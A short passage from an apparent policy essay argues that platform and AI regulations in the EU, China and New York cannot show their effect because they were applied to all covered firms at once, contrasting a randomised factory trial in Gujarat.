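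For European platforms, the equivalent would be to measure the amount of illegal or harmful material the same way every year, including on platforms with just under 45 million users, which are exempt from audits. China's pass rates show that models answer more or less as the state wants, but not whether users come to less harm. The Gujarat trial could show an effect because researchers assigned factories at random. New York, the EU and China each applied their rules to every covered company at once, so they lost the easiest way to find out whether the rules worked.
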